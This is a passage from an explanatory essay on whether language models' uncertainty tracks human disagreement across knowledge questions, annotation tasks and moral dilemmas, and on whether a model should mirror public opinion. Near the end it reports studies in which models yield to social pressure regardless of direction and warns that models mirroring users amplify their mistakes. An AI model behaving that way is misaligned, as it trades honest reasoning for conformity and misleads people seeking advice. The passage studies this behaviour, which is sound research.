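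| Questions | Number | Relation between models' and people's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, answered by older adults | 421 | weak to moderate in most models |
| Reading comprehension | 504 | present in some models only |
| Everyday opinions, in the style of a TV quiz | 8,724 | very weak in nearly all models |

Only the opinion questions, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach, have no correct answer. This time the researchers scaled human entropy to account for the number of options, and they found a very weak correlation. We'd expect this if the number of options had inflated the earlier result, but a quiz question about sunscreen also differs from a survey question about social policy in other ways.

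On the general-knowledge questions, the uncertainty of instruction-tuned models tracked people's less well than that of base models on almost every measure. The tuned models also tended to be less well calibrated to correct answers. If tuning had only made every probability more extreme, the ranking of questions by entropy should have changed little, so tuning probably also changed which questions the models were unsure about. Instruction tuning is a form of post-training, and the assistants people ask for advice are all post-trained, so a correlation from a base model is likely to overstate how well their uncertainty tracks people's.

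Moore and colleagues also removed the answer options from the general-knowledge questions and let the models answer freely. They compared the models' uncertainty with the average time people took to respond and found almost no correlation. However, the two had correlated only sporadically in the multiple-choice version too, so it isn't clear that free answers were the cause.

### Reading human disagreement from a model's activations

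A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. A *probe* is a small separate program that tries to predict something from these numbers. Moore and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each general-knowledge question and fitted a linear regression for every layer:

$$\hat{H}_i = b + \sum_j w_j a_{ij}$$

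Here $a_{ij}$ is activation $j$ for question $i$, and $\hat{H}_i$ is the predicted human entropy. The regression chooses the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ to make the predictions as close as possible to the real entropies. With a few thousand activations and only 421 questions, it could fit its training questions perfectly and still be useless on others. The researchers therefore fitted it on nine-tenths of the questions, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until every question had a prediction.

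At the best layer of Gemma 2 9B, the probe's predictions correlated with human entropy at about 0.6, while the best measure based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.32. Moore and colleagues describe this as an extreme example, but the probe did substantially better than the output probabilities in every model.

A probe can find more than the output shows because the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" depend on which answer the model favours, while the activations also carry information about the question itself. If a model has learned an obscure fact well, it may give the right letter a probability of 0.99, so its output entropy is near zero, but its activations may still reflect that the topic is obscure and that many people would get it wrong. Similarly, a model's activations could mark assisted dying as a disputed subject even if the model answers "refuse" every time. These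 probes used only knowledge questions, so whether this happens with moral dilemmas is an open question.

The comparison between 0.6 and 0.32 favours the probe in several ways. The probe was trained on human entropies, as RoBERTa was on human emotion labels, but the output measures were not. The researchers also picked the best layer after seeing the results for all of them. In addition, the probe's figure is a Pearson correlation, while the output figures are Spearman correlations. A fairer test would also fit a regression to the output measures, as the first study did.

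It is also unclear what the probe detects. It could be responding to rare names or particular topics, which a program could find by counting words. Fitting the same regression to word counts would show how much the model's own processing adds. Even then, a successful probe would show only that the information is present, not that it affects the model's answers.

The probes predicted human entropy better than they predicted response time, and the advantage grew in the later layers. Moore and colleagues suggest that models may resemble groups of people more than individuals. A simpler explanation is that average response times are noisier, because they also depend on question length and reading speed.

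### Interviews, coding and grading

Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, identified the most prominent values in each interview, and the researchers grouped these values into ten broad types, such as security and achievement. Four open models did the same task with eight combinations of prompt wording and transcript format.

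For each interview, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each of the ten values across the six experts and across the model's eight attempts, then correlated the two sets of standard deviations. The average rho across interviews was 0.46 for Qwen3 (interval 0.35 to 0.58), 0.38 for Mistral, 0.33 for Llama and 0.31 for DeepSeek.

These figures look better than those for emotions, but part of the correlation may come from values that are obviously absent from an interview. If an interviewee never mentions tradition, neither the experts nor the models will choose it, so both standard deviations are zero. Such values raise rho, as easy dilemmas do in a mixed set. Agreement among the experts was also fairly low (0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and six experts give only a rough estimate of which values experts find ambiguous. Kostina and colleagues call for more interviews.

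Their results also show that DeepSeek had about the right amount of uncertainty, but on the wrong cases. Its typical standard deviation was 0.254, against 0.252 for the experts, but it had the lowest rho and was by far the worst at identifying the values that the experts saw. Qwen3 tracked the experts best, although it varied less than they did, at 0.202.

Two other studies compared groups of texts instead of correlating single items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that human coders had classified for 14 research papers. It found that 13 models disagreed with each other more on texts where the coders disagreed. Most individual models also gave more varied answers to those texts over 64 different prompts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) includes newer models. On BABE, a set of news sentences labelled for bias, people agreed more on sentences where Luna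 and Sonnet 5 put more of their probability on one answer. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-32B and less regular on a second dataset, but people still agreed most on the texts where each model was most certain. The relationship therefore still appears in recent models, but a difference between groups can come from either a weak or a strong correlation.

One of the lowest correlations comes from the grading of students' answers. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) grouped a model's explanations for its grades by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. The correlation (rho) between this entropy and disagreement among human graders was 0.17. The graders disagreed on one science answer for which the model's reasoning was always the same, and agreed completely on a language answer for which its explanations varied widely. The varied explanations need not be a failure, since a model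 can have several good reasons for one grade.

### Reasoning and the prediction of disagreement

A researcher can ask a model to predict how people will split, instead of measuring how much the model's own answers vary. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this for detecting hate speech, recognising emotions, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies. They divided the emotion task into three yes-or-no questions, about positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, which made five datasets.

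If a share $p$ of annotators says yes, the variance of their answers is $p(1-p)$, which ranks items the same way as two-answer entropy. Ni and colleagues computed this variance for the annotators and for each model's prediction, then took the Pearson correlation between the two.

The 60 setups combined five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning, two ways of obtaining a prediction, and prompts with or without worked examples. One way of obtaining a prediction was to ask the model directly what proportion of annotators would say yes. The other was to ask it ten times for the most likely label and count the answers. Asking for the proportion gave a higher correlation in 95% of the paired comparisons, but counting answers was better at identifying the majority's label. A model may therefore be able to estimate roughly how divided people are even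 when its own repeated answers hardly vary.

The three kinds of reasoning were a direct answer from an ordinary assistant model, an answer from the same model when prompted to reason step by step, and an answer from a DeepSeek-R1 model. Developers train models like R1 with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Each R1 model was compared with an ordinary assistant built on the same base model. The table gives correlations averaged over the five model sizes, on 1,000 random items per dataset and without worked examples. The last column is for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the human labels.

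| Dataset | Direct answer | Step by step | R1 models | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The correlations in the table don't support this, since the R1 models do about as well as the others. Their evidence comes from a second test, which measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares on 200 items per dataset where between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view. The R1 models did better than the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons, and without worked examples their average distance was larger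 than that of step-by-step prompting on all five datasets.

But the coin from the moral studies, a constant prediction of 50%, would have done better on this second test than all three kinds of reasoning. On items this divided, it can never be off by more than 17 percentage points, while their averages were between 19 and 29 points. Because the test rewards predictions near 50%, it is good evidence that R1 models are too firm about items that divide people, but not that they are worse at telling which items those are. Compared with direct answers alone, the R1 models were closer to people on four of the five datasets without worked examples, but further away on four of the five with them.

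Ordinary step-by-step prompting has better support. It reduced the distance from people in about 70% of comparisons, on both the divided items and the random ones. It also raised the average correlation, by at most 0.08, on four of the five datasets when the prompt had no worked examples and on all five when it did.

Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped. To find out why, the researchers read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as rules everyone would apply the same way, while V3's took account of how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. Training on problems that each have one right answer could well produce this pattern. The sample was small and included only items on which the two models differed, so this explanation is still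 a hypothesis to test.

It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to moral dilemmas. When Sauter and Schirmer turned on reasoning for two models, the average answers to their moral scenarios barely changed. However, the models were choosing an action rather than predicting how people would choose.

### How low is weak?

Putting the main correlations side by side shows how little they have in common apart from the scale.

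| What people judged | Items | People per item | Model's uncertainty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in comments | 2,000 | 3 to 5 | entropy of 40 replies | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Opinion surveys | 2,998 | survey samples | entropy of answer letters | 0.5 or more |
| General knowledge (Gemma 2 9B) | 421 | groups of older adults | best output measure | 0.32 |
| Values in interviews | 10 in each of 12 interviews | 6 | spread over 8 prompts | 0.31 to 0.46 |
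| Hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies | 1,000 per dataset | 4 or more | predicted split | 0.10 to 0.37 |

The emotion study and the opinion surveys illustrate the difficulty. Surveys usually have hundreds or thousands of respondents, so their human entropies contain little sampling error, whereas the emotion study's entropies contain a lot because they come from only three to five annotators. If the reliability of the emotion entropies were 0.3, for example, the noise ceiling would be at most 0.55, and a rho of 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.4. If differences in the number of options between questions also inflated the survey result, the two results might reflect much the same relationship.

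The disagreement also has a different source. People disagree on general-knowledge questions because some of them don't know the answer, and facts that few people know also tend to be rare in the text that models learn from, so people and models will be unsure about the same questions. When people disagree about a dilemma involving a dying parent because their values conflict, there is no similar reason to expect a model to be unsure. The figure for general knowledge may therefore overstate how well a model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement on moral dilemmas.

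Ni and colleagues' average correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across datasets, even with the same models and method. The choice of items affected the correlations far more than the kind of reasoning did. Whether a correlation fell below a fixed cut-off for "weak", such as 0.3, would therefore depend mostly on the dataset rather than the model.

A better yardstick is a small model trained on human answers to similar items, because it shows how much of the disagreement is predictable from the text. On the emotion labels, the general-purpose models reached a little under half the correlation of the trained model, RoBERTa. In Ni and colleagues' data, direct answers reached between a third and two-thirds of the correlation of the trained model, DeBERTa, on four of the five datasets. The yardstick can fail, as it did on the fifth dataset, chatbot preference, where DeBERTa scored almost zero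 and the general-purpose models did better.

By these standards, a rho of 0.2 on moral dilemmas would be unremarkable for a model with no special training. A researcher could test whether it was low for those particular dilemmas by training a small model on the human answers to some of them and measuring its rho on the rest. If the small model reached 0.5, the assistant would be missing disagreement that is predictable from the text. If it also reached only 0.2, the dilemmas or the human data might be limiting both models.

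## What a weak correlation does and does not show

Suppose a model answers 300 moral dilemmas and has a rho of 0.2, while a small model trained on human answers to similar dilemmas reaches 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that the first model lacks calibrated moral uncertainty. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A model with calibrated moral uncertainty would be less certain about dilemmas that divide people more.
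2. Output entropy measures the model's moral uncertainty.
3. Human entropy measures the kind of disagreement that should make a model less certain.
4. The observed correlation is weak, even after allowing for measurement error.

"Calibrated" must also mean the same thing in the first premise and the conclusion. If it means matching the human answer shares, the first premise is true by definition, but the conclusion adds little beyond rho itself. The argument is worth making only if "calibrated" means having as much confidence as the available reasons justify, and the first premise is then open to dispute.

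### Should disagreement make a model less certain?

Philosophers dispute whether disagreement between equally good judges is a reason for doubt. Even if it is, there can be good reasons for a model's uncertainty not to reflect a particular disagreement, such as one that arises because people assume different facts.

The best reply is that the premise only has to hold on average. In a large set of dilemmas, people will disagree on some because of careless reading, self-interest or prejudice, but on many others because there are good reasons on both sides. A well-informed model should have some doubts about those. This seems right, but it only leads us to expect a positive correlation, which may be weak.

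### What output entropy responds to

A model's answers may vary because the reasons conflict or because of something irrelevant to the choice. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories before the MoralChoice scenarios, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They measured the probability that a model would choose the action that follows a moral rule. Unpleasant stories lowered this probability in all four models, including GPT-4.1, although two of the drops in the high-ambiguity scenarios were not statistically significant.

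The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average in low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. If a model would normally help with a probability of 0.95, a fall to 0.65 would raise its output entropy from 0.29 to 0.93 bits, as if the case were hard. Much of Llama's drop probably came from adding any story at all, since neutral and pleasant stories also lowered the probability. The largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was a little over 10 points.

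A model's verdict also depends on how the dilemma is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* altered 2,939 Reddit posts from early 2025. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as one would expect from asking the same question twice. Retelling the post from another point of view changed 24.3%, although the conflict stayed the same.

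Even the layout of the prompt affected the verdicts. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models in that study, giving the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts. Yet in a test on 100 posts, 39% of its verdicts changed when the researchers moved the instructions into a separate system message. A researcher who used only one layout would find output entropies near zero and could easily mistake them for a sign of firm moral views.

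In the same study, the correlation between output entropy and changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. But some correlation would appear even if the edits had no effect. A model that gives two verdicts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 will give different verdicts in 42% of pairs of runs, compared with 2% for a model with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

If output entropy measured moral uncertainty, we might also expect a model with higher entropy to change its answer more readily when others disagree with it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested something close to this. They had eight models rate 78 dilemmas from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). In one experiment, seven of the models then read arguments from three other agents and rated the dilemma again. Wang and Koch related these changes to the probability of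 a model's most likely rating, which usually falls as entropy rises, but not to entropy itself.

All seven models changed their rating less often when this starting probability was high, but the relationship was statistically significant in only four. The rating itself was a slightly better guide, as five of the seven models changed their rating significantly less often when it was further from the midpoint. In another experiment, each model received a single argument for a particular rating. The starting probability significantly predicted how far the model's rating moved in only one of the seven models with a usable estimate.

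A model can have low entropy without preferring either side of a dilemma. This is especially clear with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models. It gave its most likely rating an average probability of 0.98, but these ratings were spread about evenly across the whole scale, including the midpoint. When a model answers "4 out of 7" nearly every time, its output entropy is close to zero even though it has expressed no preference.

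None of these three studies seems to settle whether models are less stable where people are divided. Shaw and colleagues report their largest shift in the easy scenarios, but their method may understate shifts in the hard ones. When each action breaks a different rule, a shift towards one action raises one rule's score and lowers the other's, so the changes partly cancel out.

The wording study found that verdicts were least stable when the model had originally blamed no one (54.0% changed) or everyone (50.6%), and most stable when it had blamed only the other person (8.9%). Close calls therefore appear less stable, but the study identified them from the models' verdicts, not human votes. Wang and Koch took 56 of their dilemmas from a dataset with about 309 written human responses per dilemma. Someone could sort these responses by the option they favour and test the relationship directly.

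A defender of output entropy can reply that people's moral judgments are noisy too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, but nobody concludes from this that people have no moral doubts. Output entropy could likewise be useful despite its noise if it also varies with what it is meant to measure.

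Some evidence suggests that a language model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement on moral dilemmas. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes on models' activations to measure how far duty-based and outcome-based readings of a scenario conflicted. Output entropy tended to be higher when the conflict was greater, with a correlation of 0.36 in one model and similar results in other model families. The study didn't control for difficulty, so complicated scenarios might raise both conflict and entropy. A correlation of 0.36 also leaves about 87% of the variation in entropy unexplained.

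Training can also make a model's answers less variable without improving its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments the model itself judged best. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the model's answers to MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, so there is little reason to think the steadier answers came from better moral reasoning.

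Output entropy is therefore at best a rough measure of moral uncertainty. It is probably rougher for some models than for others, because it measures different things in a model whose answers vary only when the prompt changes and in one whose answers vary on every question.

### Which disagreement human entropy records

Human entropy also reflects more than moral disagreement, because some respondents disagree about the facts and a few answer carelessly. If factual disputes and careless answers caused most of the disagreement in a dataset, a model could have good moral judgment without its uncertainty tracking that disagreement.

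*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that much of the human disagreement on moral dilemmas is moral rather than factual. Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, along with the consequences of each action. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 on whether the person described would benefit, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. This makes a purely factual explanation less likely, but it covers only one of the facts that might matter, and three people are far too few to rank the dilemmas by disagreement.

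Human entropy also doesn't measure the doubts of people who give the same answer. Researchers can address both problems by asking respondents how sure they are and what they assumed about the facts. If rho rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when researchers exclude answers based on different assumptions, the low correlation came partly from the human data.

### What correlation should a calibrated model reach?

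Measurement error and a narrow range of dilemmas can both lower rho, but a researcher can check for them. It is much harder to say what rho a model with ideal moral uncertainty would have. Each of the first three premises links two quantities, and none of these links is perfect. Suppose that:

- the doubt that the reasons justify has a correlation of 0.6 with moral disagreement among people
- moral disagreement has a correlation of 0.7 with human entropy
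- a model's doubt has a correlation of 0.5 with its output entropy.

If the model's doubts are exactly as strong as the reasons justify, and nothing else connects these quantities, the expected correlation between human entropy and output entropy is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.21$$

An ideally calibrated model would then have about the same rho as the model in the opening example. These three figures are invented, and higher ones would make a rho of 0.2 look worse. Without some estimate of the real figures, we can't say that 0.2 is too low. The small trained model's 0.5 isn't such an estimate, because it measures how well a program can predict human disagreement, not how uncertain a model should be.

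A rho of zero would be better evidence against the model. With 300 dilemmas, its 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.11 to 0.11, which excludes 0.21. Even then, any of the links could have failed. The model may have no moral doubts, or its output entropy may not reflect the doubts it has.

### Four models with the same low correlation

Suppose four models each have a rho of 0.1 between their uncertainty and human disagreement, and one of them has a settled view that a competent adult may decide how to die. When a dying parent asks their child for help to die, that model always recommends that the child help, however evenly people divide. A researcher could test whether the view explains these answers by changing the facts of the case one at a time. If it does, the model should stop recommending help when the parent never asked to die, but not when only the name of the illness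 changes.

The researcher could also describe a conflict from each person's side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this with everyday disputes, and even after training, their model sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 44.0% of cases, which a model with a settled view shouldn't do. Passing both tests would show that the model applies its view consistently, but not that the view is right. In the kidney study, some models always chose the patient who drank less, which is a consistent rule but not a complete ethical theory. Whether the model is overconfident depends on how good the reasons for its view are, which rho does not measure.

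A model may also give one answer while saying that the matter is contested. A forced choice can't distinguish it from a model with a settled view, but we can check whether its free replies mention disagreement or doubt more often as the entropy of human judgments rises. The prompt format affects how often models withhold a verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, models that received only the post and no instructions did so in 21.0% of replies, compared with 2.0% or less under two of the structured prompts.

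A model can also become more decisive without recognising ambiguity less often. After training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model gave indirect, hedged advice on 6.2% of everyday posts, down from 25.5%, but it recognised ambiguity in the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios slightly more often (19.1%, up from 16.0%).

Mentions of disagreement have to be selective, though, because they are useless to the person asking if a model's answers include them on every question, even whether to stop for a pedestrian. When the researchers gave the model four worked examples instead of training it, it labeled 32 of 587 easy scenarios irresolvable, up from 5.

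The third model's answers waver often, but mostly because of how the dilemma is worded. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found signs of this in three open models. They told each model to reason within one ethical school, such as utilitarianism, and asked it three versions of a question about the same scenario. They translated the replies into logical statements and looked for contradictions between pairs of replies. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. Some of the contradictions may be reasonable, because the versions also varied the moral tension slightly.

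A researcher could identify a model like this by applying the split-half method to ten wordings of each dilemma. If wording explains most of the variation, the correlation between the two halves will be close to zero. Wang and Koch ran a related test on 16 dilemmas with five models. A model's most likely rating stayed the same across three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, but the order of the dilemmas by average rating barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.87. The models' preferences were therefore fairly stable, but the test doesn't show whether their uncertainty was also stable.

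The last model has real uncertainty, but about different dilemmas from the ones that divide people. It might be uncertain whether to read a dead friend's diary, which hardly divides people, and quite certain about the dying parent. If the dilemmas were ranked by the entropy of its answers, the order would stay roughly the same under new wordings. The model should also rate the two actions as about equally acceptable on the dilemmas where its answers vary, and settle on one answer when the prompt adds a fact that removes the conflict, such as that the friend had asked someone to read the diary.

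A model that is uncertain about a dilemma when most people are sure of the answer could be confused, or it could have found a difficulty that they miss. A researcher could show the model's reasons to people who were sure and see whether they become less sure. Since bad arguments can also persuade people, it would be better to have moral philosophers of different schools judge the reasons as well.

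Three of these tests are enough to tell the models apart:

| Model | Answers follow the relevant facts | Mentions of disagreement track human entropy | Entropy ranking repeats with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled view | yes | no | too little variation to tell |
| Decides, but says the matter is contested | yes | yes | too little variation to tell |
| Depends on wording | no | no | no |
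| Has doubts about other cases | yes | no | yes |

A real model probably handles different topics in different ways. Its answers could consistently take one side on honesty, change with the wording of questions about loyalty, and describe assisted dying as contested. The results would then differ by topic.

### Why a high correlation would not be proof either

A model with a rho of 0.8 may have learned from news reports and polls how people divide on familiar questions such as assisted dying and abortion, and may give its answers in roughly those proportions. Developers can also train a model directly to match human disagreement. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* describes a method that does this and also rewards the model for identifying the cues in a text that lead people to disagree. The same approach could presumably produce a high correlation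 on moral dilemmas, but the model would have learned about people's opinions and not necessarily about the strength of the reasons on each side.

A model can predict that people will disagree without being in doubt itself, just as a pollster can forecast a close election without being undecided about her own vote. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes what models call right, what they predict people would do, and what they decide themselves. On a subset of the scenarios, the rank correlation between models' predictions and people's answers was above 0.90, although the predictions were off by about 23 percentage points on average. If a model's own answers varied in line with predictions like these, its entropy could track human disagreement very closely without the model being in any doubt about what is right.

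A model's uncertainty could also be a response to words that mark a topic as controversial. Suppose a set contains 100 dilemmas that divide people equally deeply and 100 on which nearly everyone agrees. Words such as "abortion" or "euthanasia" appear in 90 of the divisive dilemmas and 10 of the others. If a model were uncertain about every dilemma that contains such a word and no others, its uncertainty would have a correlation of 0.8 with human disagreement.

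A researcher could separate the effect of controversial words from the effect of disagreement by adding two kinds of question. Some would be easy questions about controversial topics, such as whether a clinic that performs abortions should sterilise its instruments. Others would be divisive questions without the usual controversial words, such as whether to miss a sister's wedding to care for a sick friend. If those words appear equally often in easy and divisive questions, a model that reacts only to them will show no correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement.

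Moral uncertainty should also respond to reasons more than to pressure. The design of *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) could help test this. Nine models answered factual and moral questions after reading that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, which sometimes matched the benchmark's and sometimes didn't. On moral questions, the models were no more likely to follow pressure towards the benchmark's answer than pressure away from it, which the study calls "directional blindness". The benchmark's moral answers are only a reference point, but a model that gives way equally in both directions doesn't seem to be weighing the question itself.

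An adviser in real doubt should also act differently from a confident one. If a model is unsure whether the child should help the parent to die, it has a reason to suggest steps that keep both choices open, such as asking a specialist whether the pain could be controlled. If its answers vary between "refuse" and "help" over 100 conversations, but each one recommends an irreversible step without reservation, its high output entropy looks more like randomness than doubt.

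### Should a model mirror the public?

It is not obvious that one adviser should reproduce a population's split at all, although a close match with human disagreement has so far been treated here as good, at least in moderation.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that when a question has no single correct answer, alignment means faithfully representing the range of morally plausible judgments in a population, including disagreement and indecision. One reason to agree is that many people use the same model. If many families follow its advice about a dying parent, a model that mirrors the public leaves the overall split in their decisions roughly as it would have been without the model. Mirroring also stops the company that trained the model from settling a disputed moral question for everyone.

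The other view is that an adviser should give the answer it has the best reasons for and report that people disagree. If it samples its answers instead, two people in the same position can receive opposite advice, and nobody could give them a reason for the difference. A user who dislikes the advice can ask again until she gets the answer she wants. Users also don't learn that people disagree, because each sees only one answer.

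The number of people who hold a view is also a poor substitute for reasons. Wang and Koch argue that headcount isn't evidence, and that models should change their judgments according to the strength of the reasons they are given. They also warn that a model that merely mirrors its users may amplify their mistakes. They are writing about social pressure on a model, but the point also applies to surveys, because a model that mirrors a prejudiced population will give prejudiced advice in the same proportion. Matching a model to public opinion also requires choosing which population to match.

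Supporters of mirroring can answer the complaint about unequal treatment by pointing to lotteries. If two patients have equally good claims to one kidney, a coin toss gives each of them a chance, while a model that always chooses the younger patient gives the older one none. This is a good argument for chance when the reasons are evenly balanced. But it supports a 50/50 lottery that everyone knows about, not a hidden 55/45 one that copies a survey. It is also weaker for personal advice, where the people asking aren't competing for the same thing.

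Reporting the disagreement may not be enough to protect people's independence. In the ChatGPT experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a recommendation changed people's judgments about as much without an argument as with one, so a sentence about how people divide might not offset its effect. But the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that people take account of how others' verdicts split, at least when no one is also recommending an answer.

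An experiment could settle part of this dispute by randomly assigning people to an adviser that mirrors the public, one that gives a single reasoned answer, or one that gives the same answer and also explains how people divide and why. Researchers would then measure how varied people's judgments were and whether they could state the best argument for the other side. If the judgments of people who received the explanation were about as varied as those of people who received no advice, the main case for mirroring would be much weaker.

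A researcher who wants to simulate survey respondents needs a model whose answers mirror the spread of human answers. But for someone who wants advice, a reasoned answer with an honest account of the disagreement seems better than a sampled one. A model that always gives the same advice can therefore be a good adviser even though its rho is undefined. The more people disagree about a dilemma, the more often it should tell users that others would answer differently, and the better it should explain why.
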